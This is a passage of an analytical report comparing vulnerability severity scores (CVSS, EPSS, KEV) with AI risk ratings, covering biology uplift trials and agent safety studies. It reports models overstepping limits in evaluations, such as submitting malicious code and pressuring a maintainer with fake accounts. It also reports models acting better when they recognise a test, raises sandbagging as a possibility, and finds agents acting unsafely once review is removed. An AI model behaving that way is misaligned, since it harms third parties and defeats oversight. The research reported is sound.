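| On the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| Expected on a random list | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| On neither list | 21 | 6 |

Both systems did better than chance in both periods, but both missed most of the flaws that were later added to KEV. In 2025 EPSS was clearly ahead. Seventeen of the later KEV entries were on only one of the two lists, and 14 of those were on the EPSS list. If the two systems were equally good and the flaws were independent, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. Flaws in the same product often aren't independent, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. For that reason, Martinuz and Ceravolo didn't run a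 significance test.

The result for early 2026 is much weaker evidence. Only three flaws were on just one list, two of them on the CVSS list, so the lead of 4 to 3 could easily be due to luck. It could also be due to how the researchers broke ties.

### Thousands of flaws tied at 9.8

CVSS has so few possible scores that many flaws tie. In the 2025 group, 241 flaws scored above 9.8 and 3,743 scored exactly 9.8. The list had 1,919 places, which left 1,678 for the tied flaws. CVSS scores could not separate these flaws, so Martinuz and Ceravolo filled the remaining 87% of the list by a tie-breaking rule they had chosen in advance, taking the flaws with the earliest publication dates.

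| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws above 9.8 (later in KEV) | 241 (3) | 169 (1) |
| Flaws tied at 9.8 (later in KEV) | 3,743 (6) | 1,434 (4) |
| Places left for tied flaws | 1,678 | 589 |
| Later KEV entries the list could include | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Average if chance broke the ties | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Actual result | 5 | 4 |

The average is the number of KEV entries above the tie plus the number expected from within it. For 2025, that is 3 + (1,678 × 6 ÷ 3,743), or 5.7.

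Even the luckiest choice among tied flaws would have put only 9 later KEV entries on the CVSS list for 2025, compared with 16 on the EPSS list. In early 2026, the tie-breaking rule decided which system came out ahead. The CVSS list filled up with flaws published by 11 February, which happened to include three of the four tied flaws that later entered KEV. The fourth was published on 11 March, too late to make the list. With ties broken at random, the CVSS list would have averaged 2.6 later KEV entries, slightly fewer than the 3 on the EPSS list. Ties barely affected EPSS, which had only seven flaws at its cutoff score in 2025 and five in 2026.

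A company with a fixed cutoff doesn't have to break ties, because it treats every flaw at 9.8 the same way, but it can't control how many flaws it has to handle. Accepting everything at 9.8 or above would have more than doubled the 2025 list, from 1,919 flaws to 3,984, or about 10% of all the flaws. The longer list would have included nine of the 40 later KEV entries. An EPSS list with 10% of the flaws included 20.

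The 2026 result also changed with the size of the list. When each list held 1% of the flaws, the EPSS list included two that were later added to KEV and the CVSS list included one, regardless of how ties were broken. At 10%, CVSS had five and EPSS had three, but eleven flaws are too few to rank the systems.

The results depended heavily on who supplied the CVSS scores. In the 2025 group, NVD had supplied the score for only 19.6% of the flaws, and other organisations, such as vendors, had supplied 62.8%. The rest, including six of the 40 flaws that later entered KEV, had no usable score. When Martinuz and Ceravolo removed the scores from organisations other than NVD, the number of later KEV entries on the CVSS list fell from 5 to 1 in 2025 and from 4 to 0 in 2026. A company that trusts only NVD's scores would have had almost no warning from CVSS, mainly because NVD had not scored most of the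 flaws within 30 days.

### KEV as a record of exploitation

KEV is a stricter record than the EPSS sensor data, since CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of real exploitation. The sensors can't distinguish a criminal's attack from a researcher's test of the same attack. But KEV is very incomplete. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines as decoys, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against them. Garrity reports that only 12 of those were in KEV. In the 2023 study by Jacobs and colleagues, KEV contained 5.9% of the flaws that the sensors had detected under attack in one month.

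Some of the catalogue's gaps are systematic. Hellsten and colleagues (some of whom work for Lockheed Martin, which has a competing score) mention that a flaw may be missing because the vendor hasn't acknowledged it or no patch exists. CISA also has federal agencies in mind, so it may never notice a flaw in a small shop's website software. If its staff hear sooner about attacks that do spectacular damage, tests against KEV will make CVSS look like a better predictor than it is. The entry dates are also a problem because they record when CISA listed a flaw, and attackers may have started exploiting it months earlier.

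An efficiency calculated from KEV is therefore too low. In the 2025 group, 0.26% of the flaws on the CVSS list and 0.83% of those on the EPSS list later entered KEV, but attackers surely used more. The comparison between the two lists is more reliable, as long as the exploited flaws missing from KEV resemble those in it. Using both KEV and the sensor data helps because KEV records too little exploitation and the sensors record too much. On both records, high CVSS scores predict exploitation better than chance. EPSS does better than CVSS on the sensor data and in the 2025 group, but the 2026 group is too small to show whether it does there.

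### What a severity cutoff selects

Defenders of CVSS can fairly object that the base score is meant to rate technical severity, while all these studies test whether it predicts exploitation. Empirical Security points out, though, that many practitioners expect it to track exploitation anyway. The objection defends the score itself, but not rules such as the 14-day deadline in Cyber Essentials, because a deadline implies that a fix is urgent, and urgency depends on whether an attack is likely soon.

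A stronger defence of CVSS is that efficiency and coverage give every exploited flaw equal weight. Missing a flaw that lets attackers take over a hospital's servers counts the same as missing one that lets them deface a web page. In the 2020 data, attackers exploited flaws scored 9 and above between six and seven times as often as those scored from 4 to 6.9. If a successful attack on one of the higher-scored flaws also did three times the damage, the expected loss per flaw would be about 20 times as high. A patching decision depends on both the likelihood of exploitation and the damage it would do. CVSS was built to rate the damage, but none of these studies measured it, so they can't show how much CVSS contributes to that part of the decision.

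Suppose the patching agent from earlier, which has a cutoff of 7.0, receives 1,000 new flaws and attackers will use 14 of them, in line with VulnCheck's 1.4%. With the effort and coverage that Empirical Security measured in 2025, the agent would patch 507 flaws immediately, including about ten of the 14. The other four would wait for the weekly review among the 493 flaws scored below 7.0. Raising the cutoff to about 9 would reduce the immediate work to about 150 flaws, but based on the 2020 and 2023 studies, these would include only five to seven of the 14.

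The cutoff thus selects flaws that would do serious damage in a reasonable worst case, and attackers favour the group scoring 9 and above. But the agent can't use the score to decide which of several thousand flaws at 9.8 to patch first, and a score below the cutoff is poor evidence that a flaw can safely wait. For both decisions, the agent would need other information, starting with whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw.

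## Whether AI capability and action-risk ratings predict harm

There is no record of harm from AI comparable to the attack data used to test CVSS, so most studies of AI ratings don't test whether they predict harm itself. A model's score on a biology benchmark might predict its scores on other tests, how much an untrained person achieves with its help, or how much harm people suffer after its release. A score that predicts one of these well may predict the next poorly. A model may answer questions about laboratory work better than most virologists and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience, and few of the people it could help want to hurt anyone.

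### What the biology benchmarks suggested

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The figure comes from a post for METR (2026) by someone who co-authored the largest laboratory trial so far.

Novices also gained a great deal from models on computer-based biology tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also tried. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' best answers.

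A developer could reasonably have concluded from these results that its models gave novices significant help, which is roughly how thresholds such as CB-1 define the danger. However, the tests did not require participants to keep cells alive.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

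The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone and without instructions. They had a goal for each task and a list of materials, some of which were irrelevant. The five tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the product was a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had made them.

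| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Finished the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Finished the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. The last row appears to favour the models, but it excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions, which weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. It is also one of several outcomes the researchers tested.

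The models did seem to help participants make progress. Those who had them finished the cell task about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached each of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks, except the end of the DNA task. In an analysis they devised after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced that chance, to 2.62.

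So few people finished the core tasks that the trial provided little evidence about whether models helped with them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, while experts and professional forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rate in the internet group was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. The results are hard to reconcile with the gain of 15 percentage points that the forecasters expected, but not with a doubling of the odds.

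Even a precise answer would not have settled whether a model had crossed a threshold, because "significantly help" could mean a rise from 6.6% to 12% or a much larger one. The trial did provide a baseline for novices without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement, according to METR's post.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, which is what people learn about a craft by doing it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better models might not help much.

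The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported a reanalysis by researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND, who read the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. The first step of that task was to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17, which needs no manual skill.

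The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones at the bench.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the group with models |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | 29 |
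| Succeeded | 12 |

The share of people who got through the manual part rises from 12 of 56 (21%) on the original count to 12 of 29 (41%) on the new one. If all 60 people had received correct advice and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have got through instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the reanalysis is good evidence that the models' mistakes were part of the barrier, and developers can fix those more easily than a novice's technique.

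### What the trial says about later models

In the trial, novices had four hours' training in using mid-2025 models, and the models did not greatly increase the number who finished. This result doesn't show that later models are safe. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes seen in the chats and handle poorly written prompts better.

Results about language models often go out of date. Queen and Zou (*The shelf life of LLM findings*, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their measure, 44% had expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% had weakened. The expired findings were mostly about errors that newer models no longer make, and bad advice about DNA is an error of that kind. The need for hands-on laboratory skill may last longer, though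 robots could reduce it. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks for agents, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA.

No one appears to have published a completed laboratory trial of 2026 models. The closest new evidence is a study of written plans in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The developer, Reflection, asked a small group of novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus using either its own model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements necessary for success in a laboratory, and the Beam group did worse. This suggests that Beam adds little for a person who already has Kimi K3. The study didn't measure how much either model helps compared with having neither, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

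Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an outside evaluation, included in OpenAI's system card, of how much of a laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself. The workflow is simulated, so the evaluation may miss the same practical difficulties as the older benchmarks. RAND researchers found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but that some hard ones still separate stronger models from weaker ones. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, report that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that should, in theory, matter for real-world risk, though only a trial with people could confirm that they do.

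The trial by Hong and colleagues took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Money is less of an obstacle than time, since the trial cost $1.9 million and one leading biology benchmark cost an estimated $2.9 million. METR's post proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks still mean what developers think, while developers keep using benchmarks for each release. That seems the best available plan, though developers would rely for up to six months at a time on scores that nobody has checked against what people can do.

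### From help to harm

The last link, from a person's ability to the harm that follows, rests on forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes the forecasting exercise that accompanied the trial. Forecasters associated a future trial result in which models made novices five times as successful with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expect harm to grow much more slowly than ability, which makes sense if most would-be attackers lack the materials, the patience or the wish to go through with it. But their forecasts for the trial itself were roughly twice the actual success rate without models and five times the rate with them, so the doubling is only a rough guess.

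No outcome data show whether models above a weapons threshold cause more harm than models below it. Such data would also be hard to interpret, because developers apply stronger safeguards to models that cross the threshold. If the safeguards work, a dangerous model causes no harm, and its rating looks like a false alarm. CVSS researchers have less of this problem, since sensors record attempts to exploit a flaw even when most owners have patched it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a count of the dangerous requests that a developer's classifiers block. This would measure how often people try to misuse a model, but not how often they would have succeeded.

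### Models that recognise a test

Using a pre-release score to predict harm also means assuming that the model will behave the same way after release. In the July 2026 hacking exercise mentioned earlier, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 open internet access and the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the problem when it noticed unusual data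 transfers.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier, partly similar incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

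In these cases the belief that nothing was real may have made the behaviour worse, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a developer could explain away almost any bad result.

Good results are harder to interpret. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement.

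Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose a model would attack in 20% of cases it takes to be real, but in only 2% of those it recognises as tests:

| Share of test runs the model recognises | Attack rate in testing | Attack rate in cases it takes to be real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% |
| 80% | 5.6% | 20% |
| 95% | 2.9% | 20% |

If one model recognised the test in 50% of runs and the next did so in 80%, the measured attack rate would fall by half even if both models behaved the same way when they believed the situation was real. A developer could count only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

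Capability scores would have a similar problem if a model recognised a test and deliberately did badly on it. The July exercise is not an example of this, because the model went to great lengths to succeed.

### Agents that know a risk and take it

Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI reports that telling the model the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

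An earlier study measured this gap in everyday tasks. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, ran agents in a simulated environment with tools for such things as files and money. They kept 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky and built three tests from each:

- In the knowledge test, the model read a short description, such as an agent deleting files to free up space without checking whether they mattered, and said whether this was risky. Models passed more than 98% of the time.
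- In the identification test, the model judged the full record of the same run. Pass rates fell to between 60.3% and 88.4%.
- In the execution test, the model took over just before the risky step. It acted with complete safety in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases.

The first figure overstates the models' ability to judge risk, because the right answer was always yes and a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The last figure comes from a strict test. Every scenario had already caused at least one agent to fail, and a pass required the top safety score. Most of the models also date from 2024. But the gap between judging and acting is too wide for these factors to explain fully, and it was no smaller in the more capable models.

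Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer and older models in *AURA-Eval*, a benchmark separate from AURA, the action gate described earlier. They took 157 records of agents at work, stopped each at the point where something could go wrong, and asked a model for its next thought and action. Then they changed one feature at a time. For example, a request to shut down a computer at midnight is harmless if the computer is running video software but dangerous if it is running an intensive-care monitor.

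A large part of the result depended on whether the agent could do what the user wanted safely:

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way existed | Unsafe actions when none existed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4% to 7.4% | 26.8% to 40.0% |
| General open-weight | 12.0% to 21.5% | 57.9% to 82.6% |

Shang and colleagues looked for signs of risk awareness in the models' reasoning before each action, rather than asking them about the risk. Unsafe actions most often followed reasoning in which the model showed no sign of noticing a risk. Frontier models generally acted more safely when they had weighed the risk, but the small model Llama 3.1 8B still acted unsafely about half the time after spelling out what could go wrong. The bigger problem for the stronger models may therefore be that, while working, they don't consider risks they would identify if asked.

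Removing oversight had the largest effect of the changes. Shang and colleagues took cases in which an agent had acted safely and removed any chance to review the action before it took effect. The agent then acted unsafely in 45 of 86 cases (52%). In one scenario, models that had withheld customers' personal data shared it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and left. The sample is small, but the result is a warning to any company that plans to stop reviewing an agent's actions because the agent has behaved well under review.

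### How accurately a model can rate an action

If a model spots risks better as a judge than as an agent, a company has reason to gate the model's actions by having a second copy check each one before it runs. Tang and colleagues built such a checker. It first rewrites the situation as a short general description, because models judge those best, then rejects actions that look risky and makes the agent try again.

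| Base model | Safe runs, agent alone | With a safety instruction | With the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Average of all eight models tested | 14.0% | 45.3% | 69.3% |

On average, the checker cut the share of runs that weren't fully safe from 86% to 31%. Every scenario contained a risk, so the figures don't measure how often the checker would stop a harmless action.

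Shang and colleagues used panels of language models to label actions as safe or unsafe and compared the labels with people's. A panel of five models agreed with the human label on 66 of 84 actions, or 78.6%, while pairs of human annotators agreed 88.9% of the time. When all five models gave the same label, it matched the human label 97.4% of the time. A gate could therefore act on unanimous labels and send the rest to a person. It would probably be less accurate than these panels, though, because Shang and colleagues gave the panels a written explanation of the risk in each scenario, which a gate would not have.

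Both sets of figures come from scenarios that researchers chose or wrote because something could go wrong in them. Most actions in daily use are harmless, so a gate's error rates could be quite different in practice.

### Records of what agents did

For agents, there are at least some real incidents. After the four break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that such events are rare, but a model did the reviewing, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

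Four incidents in 481 million transcripts cannot be read as a rate of harm, because most of those agents had no way to reach a real system. The search also covered only internal work, not customers' use. To test whether an action gate's scores predict harm, a company would need the score each action received before it ran and a record of what the action did. No published dataset appears to contain both.

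A company could have people check a random sample of the actions its gate approves, but the sample would have to be large. If reviewers checked 300 actions and found none harmful, the true share of harmful actions could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. For an agent that takes 10,000 approved actions a month, that could mean up to 100 harmful ones a month.

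## How ratings change after disclosure and after release

A gate reads a rating at one moment, and a month later the same flaw or model may have a different one. With CVSS, this can happen in four ways:

- The score arrives late. The flaw is public, but nobody has rated it yet.
- An assessor corrects a score after finding a mistake or learning something new.
- A second organisation publishes its own score, and a company's software switches to it.
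- The danger changes while the score stays the same, for example because criminals have begun to use the flaw.

Each problem needs a different remedy. More analysts would help with late scores, but even a score published immediately wouldn't show when attacks begin, because the base metrics don't measure attackers' activity. AI ratings can change in the same four ways, and a developer can also change the definition of a level.

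### Flaws published without a score

For *Half-Day Vulnerabilities* (2023), Khanmohammadi and Khoury downloaded NVD's data every night from June to August 2021. Of the 14,896 CVEs they saw, 5,270 (35%) first appeared without a score.

| What happened to the 5,270 by the end of the study | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received a version 3 score | 3,612 | 69% |
| Received an update, but no score | 334 | 6% |
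| Received no update | 1,324 | 25% |

The flaws that received a score waited an average of 11.6 days for it according to the paper's results, or 13.5 days according to its summary. Both figures understate the delay because they leave out flaws that were still waiting when the study ended. A company that waited for a score before acting would have used up most of a 14-day deadline like the one in Cyber Essentials.

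The company also couldn't assume that unscored flaws were mild. In Khanmohammadi and Khoury's published counts, 57% of the 3,278 flaws scored later were High or Critical, compared with 66% of the 757 scored at once. They report no statistically significant difference in severity between the two groups, though the counts suggest a modest one.

An older study, *A Look at the Time Delays in CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (Ruohonen, 2018), found shorter delays. It examined 88,090 CVEs with version 2 scores, and half had a score within a day of publication. A few, mostly old flaws, waited a decade for NVD to score them, but delays shrank over the years. A flaw's severity barely predicted how long its score would take. The two studies are compatible because Ruohonen's figure covers all scored flaws, while the 2021 average covers only those that started without a score.

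### NIST stops scoring everything

The delays became much worse in 2024. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* recounts that NIST, which runs NVD, relies on contractors for the analysis and had no adequate replacement ready when it needed a new contractor. The backlog of unprocessed flaws grew from about 13,000 in 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. In May 2026, the Department of Commerce OIG's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* concluded that NIST had not managed the database well enough to clear the backlog or keep up with new submissions.

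By then NIST had given up trying to analyse every flaw. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced several changes:

- It no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the CNA has already given one.
- It gives priority to flaws in KEV, in software that the federal government uses and in software it classes as critical.
- It reanalyses a flaw whose entry has changed only if it knows of a change that materially affects its earlier analysis.
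- It moved the backlog of flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

NIST gave its workload as the reason. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

NVD now rates only a small minority of new flaws. The share it rates fell from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth by mid-2026, according to *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated* (Poleg, 2026). Of the 13,441 CVEs published in the two months after the announcement, 2,645 (20%) had a NIST score, according to *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026). The two figures cover different months, and Poleg counts only version 3 ratings, so they needn't match exactly.

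Most flaws still have a score from the organisation that reported them. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, the share with no usable CVSS score 30 days after publication fell from 17.6% for the 2025 flaws to 8.0% for those of early 2026, before the new policy began. But second scores have become scarce, which is awkward for rules that name NVD as the source. Bos gives the example of FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, which tells providers to use NIST's version 3 score.

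NIST does seem to have become faster at analysing the flaws it selects. The median time to analysis fell from more than ten days in January to just under two in June, according to Bos. But like the 2021 average, this median leaves out flaws that are still waiting. At the end of the two months, 1,583 of the 8,342 flaws that NIST had selected were still waiting. Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that NIST asked the public in August how it should modernise the database to suit AI-powered vulnerability research.

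### Who corrects a wrong score

According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, NVD analysts now score a flaw only if nobody else has, with two exceptions. Analysts may replace a score if they notice during other work that public information or the CVSS guidelines don't support it, and users can ask for a score. A second experienced team member checks the results before publication. Anyone who disputes an NVD score can write in with public evidence, and NVD publishes a log of changes to each entry.

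According to NIST's *General FAQs*, the analysts follow an official policy of assuming the worst when facts are missing, to avoid understating severity. Scores produced this way should fall more often than they rise as facts come in, provided somebody revisits them. NIST relies largely on outsiders to point out new information. Vendors have an obvious reason to ask for lower scores, but few people have a comparable reason to ask for higher ones.

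Daniel Stenberg, the curl founder whose dispute with CISA appeared earlier, had made a similar complaint about NVD. In *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (daniel.haxx.se), he describes CVE-2022-42915, a flaw that could make curl free the same memory twice. Curl's security team rated it Medium, partly because an attacker would have only a very short time to exploit it, but NVD gave it 9.8. GitHub's advisory database then copied the NVD score, and Stenberg had no way to dispute it there.

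The short time window explains only part of this gap. If NVD's 9.8 came from the usual metric values for a flaw that gives a remote attacker full control, changing Attack Complexity from Low to High would lower Exploitability from 3.89 to 2.22 and the score to 8.1, which is still High. Curl's maintainers also considered how common the vulnerable configuration was, which the base score ignores, so the two ratings partly measured different things.

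Stenberg also found that some of curl's flaws had entered the CVE catalogue without a severity rating because the company that submitted them hadn't passed the rating on. He accepted that NVD had good reason to score those, but he wanted it to rescore the others only when the original rating was obviously wrong. NIST adopted a similar policy in 2026. The change should please maintainers who rate their flaws carefully, but it offers less protection against a vendor that plays down its flaws, since an analyst may never look at the score.

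### A flaw scored 9.9 and then 8.8

Martinuz and Ceravolo use CVE-2025-68613 to show why the date on which a company looks up a score matters. The flaw is in n8n, a program that automates routine tasks across applications. Anyone whose account can edit an automated task may be able to run code of their choice on the machine running n8n.

GitHub published the flaw on 19 December 2025, and NVD later added its own assessment. The copy of NVD's record in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-68613* (2025) contains both sets of answers, which differ only on Scope:

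| | GitHub | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Weight for Privileges Required: Low | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Impact | 6.05 | 5.87 |
| Exploitability | 3.11 | 2.84 |
| Sum, before rounding | 9.89 (after × 1.08) | 8.71 |
| Score | 9.9, Critical | 8.8, High |

This was a second assessment rather than a correction, and GitHub's score stayed in the record. Scope is also the metric on which the professional assessors studied by Wunder and colleagues did little better than chance.

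Suppose a company's patching agent installs an update immediately if the flaw it fixes scores 9.0 or above, and leaves all other updates for later review. Like the payment-card scanner described earlier, it uses NVD's score if there is one. The table shows what the agent would have done if it had checked the flaw on each date.

| Date | State of the threat | Score the agent uses | Result at a cutoff of 9.0 |
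|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 (day 7) | EPSS 0.035 | 9.9 from GitHub | Patches immediately |
| 18 January 2026 (day 30) | EPSS 0.638 | 8.8 from NVD | Leaves the flaw for review |
| 3 March | CISA marks exploitation as active | 8.8 | Leaves the flaw for review |
| 11 March | CISA adds the flaw to KEV | 8.8 | Leaves the flaw for review |

The estimated chance of exploitation rose eighteenfold in a little over three weeks, while the severity score fell below the cutoff. An agent that checked in December would have patched in time, but one that first found an old copy of n8n in late January would have left it unpatched, even though attackers were already using the flaw. Akamai, a security company, saw the attacks on its decoy systems that month, and Intel 471's *CVE-2025-68613 Zerobot botnet exploits critical vulnerability impacting n8n AI orchestration platform* dates them to mid-January.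 NIST's *CVE-2025-68613* shows that the flaw was added to KEV about eight weeks later, with a deadline of 25 March for federal agencies.

An EPSS cutoff of 10% would have done the opposite, triggering no action on day 7 and urgent action by day 30. That might have been too late for some systems, since the first known attacks had begun by about then. Acting when either score met its cutoff would have caught the flaw on all four dates. A CVSS cutoff of 7.0 would have done the same, but it would also have required many more urgent updates.

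That March, news reports also gave the flaw different scores. heise online's *n8n* gave it 8.8, while Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in n8n to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, gave it 10.0. The 10.0 probably came from the official CVE entry, MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025), which pairs GitHub's answers with a score of 10, although the formula produces 9.9 from those answers.

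If GitHub had published the flaw after April 2026, NVD would normally not have added a second score to the 9.9, and the agent would have kept treating the flaw as urgent. That would have been a better result here, but only by luck, because in another case the missing score might have been the higher one.

### How much an urgent list changes in three weeks

One example can't show how often this happens. Martinuz and Ceravolo also measured how much the top 5% of all flaws changed between day 7 and day 30 after publication.

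| | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the CVSS list replaced | 24.6% | 20.1% |
| Share of the EPSS list replaced | 13.5% | 15.4% |
| Distance that the most mobile tenth of flaws moved or exceeded, CVSS | 3.6% of the ranking | 5.1% |
| The same, EPSS | 7.6% | 18.7% |

The 2025 lists had about 1,900 places, so roughly 470 flaws dropped off the CVSS list and about 260 dropped off the EPSS list. More flaws dropped off the CVSS list even though a base score is supposed to be permanent and EPSS changes daily. Across the whole 2025 ranking, however, the larger movements were under EPSS, where a tenth of the flaws moved by around 2,900 places or more, compared with about 1,400 under CVSS.

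The likely explanation is that EPSS and CVSS scores change in different parts of the ranking. Most EPSS scores are tiny and close together, so a small change can move a flaw past thousands of others without bringing it near the top. Most CVSS scores don't change, but the changes that do occur can easily affect the list. Some flaws receive their first score after day 7, and NVD's scores replace other organisations'. Thousands of flaws also share a score of 9.8, and the researchers break ties in favour of earlier publication dates, so a new arrival can push a flaw published later off the list. Part of the CVSS turnover therefore comes from the tie-breaking rule rather than from a reassessment of a flaw's severity.

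A company could wait for the scores to settle, but attackers would exploit some flaws in the meantime. CISA added 60 of the 2025 flaws to KEV in the 180 days after day 7, including 22 by day 30. A company that waited until day 30 would have been too late for more than a third of these flaws. Because attacks start before CISA lists a flaw, the company would have been late by more than the time since listing.

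### AI models whose treatment changed

Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 4 resembles the handling of a vulnerability whose severity score arrives late. The company released the model on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, before it knew whether they were necessary. It left open whether it might relax them if further testing showed the model didn't need them, but the evidence was still inconclusive nine months later. Cyber Essentials takes a similarly cautious approach to flaws whose severity is not stated.

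Acting first and measuring later worked because Anthropic could run the model behind its classifiers in the meantime. The classifiers blocked some users' harmless requests, but withholding the model for nine months would have been much more disruptive.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later widened access, and by November it was offering Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations.

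Anthropic changed the safeguards and the group of users, and judged the combination acceptable. It did not decide that the ability was harmless, and it did not re-rate one model, because Mythos 5.2 is a later model than Mythos Preview. A single severity level for the model would have hidden the role of safeguards and users, since the public and approved organisations use the same model under different conditions.

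Anthropic's risk verdict was also less favourable in August 2026 than in February. But the two reports covered different models, so the change combines a reassessment with a change of models.

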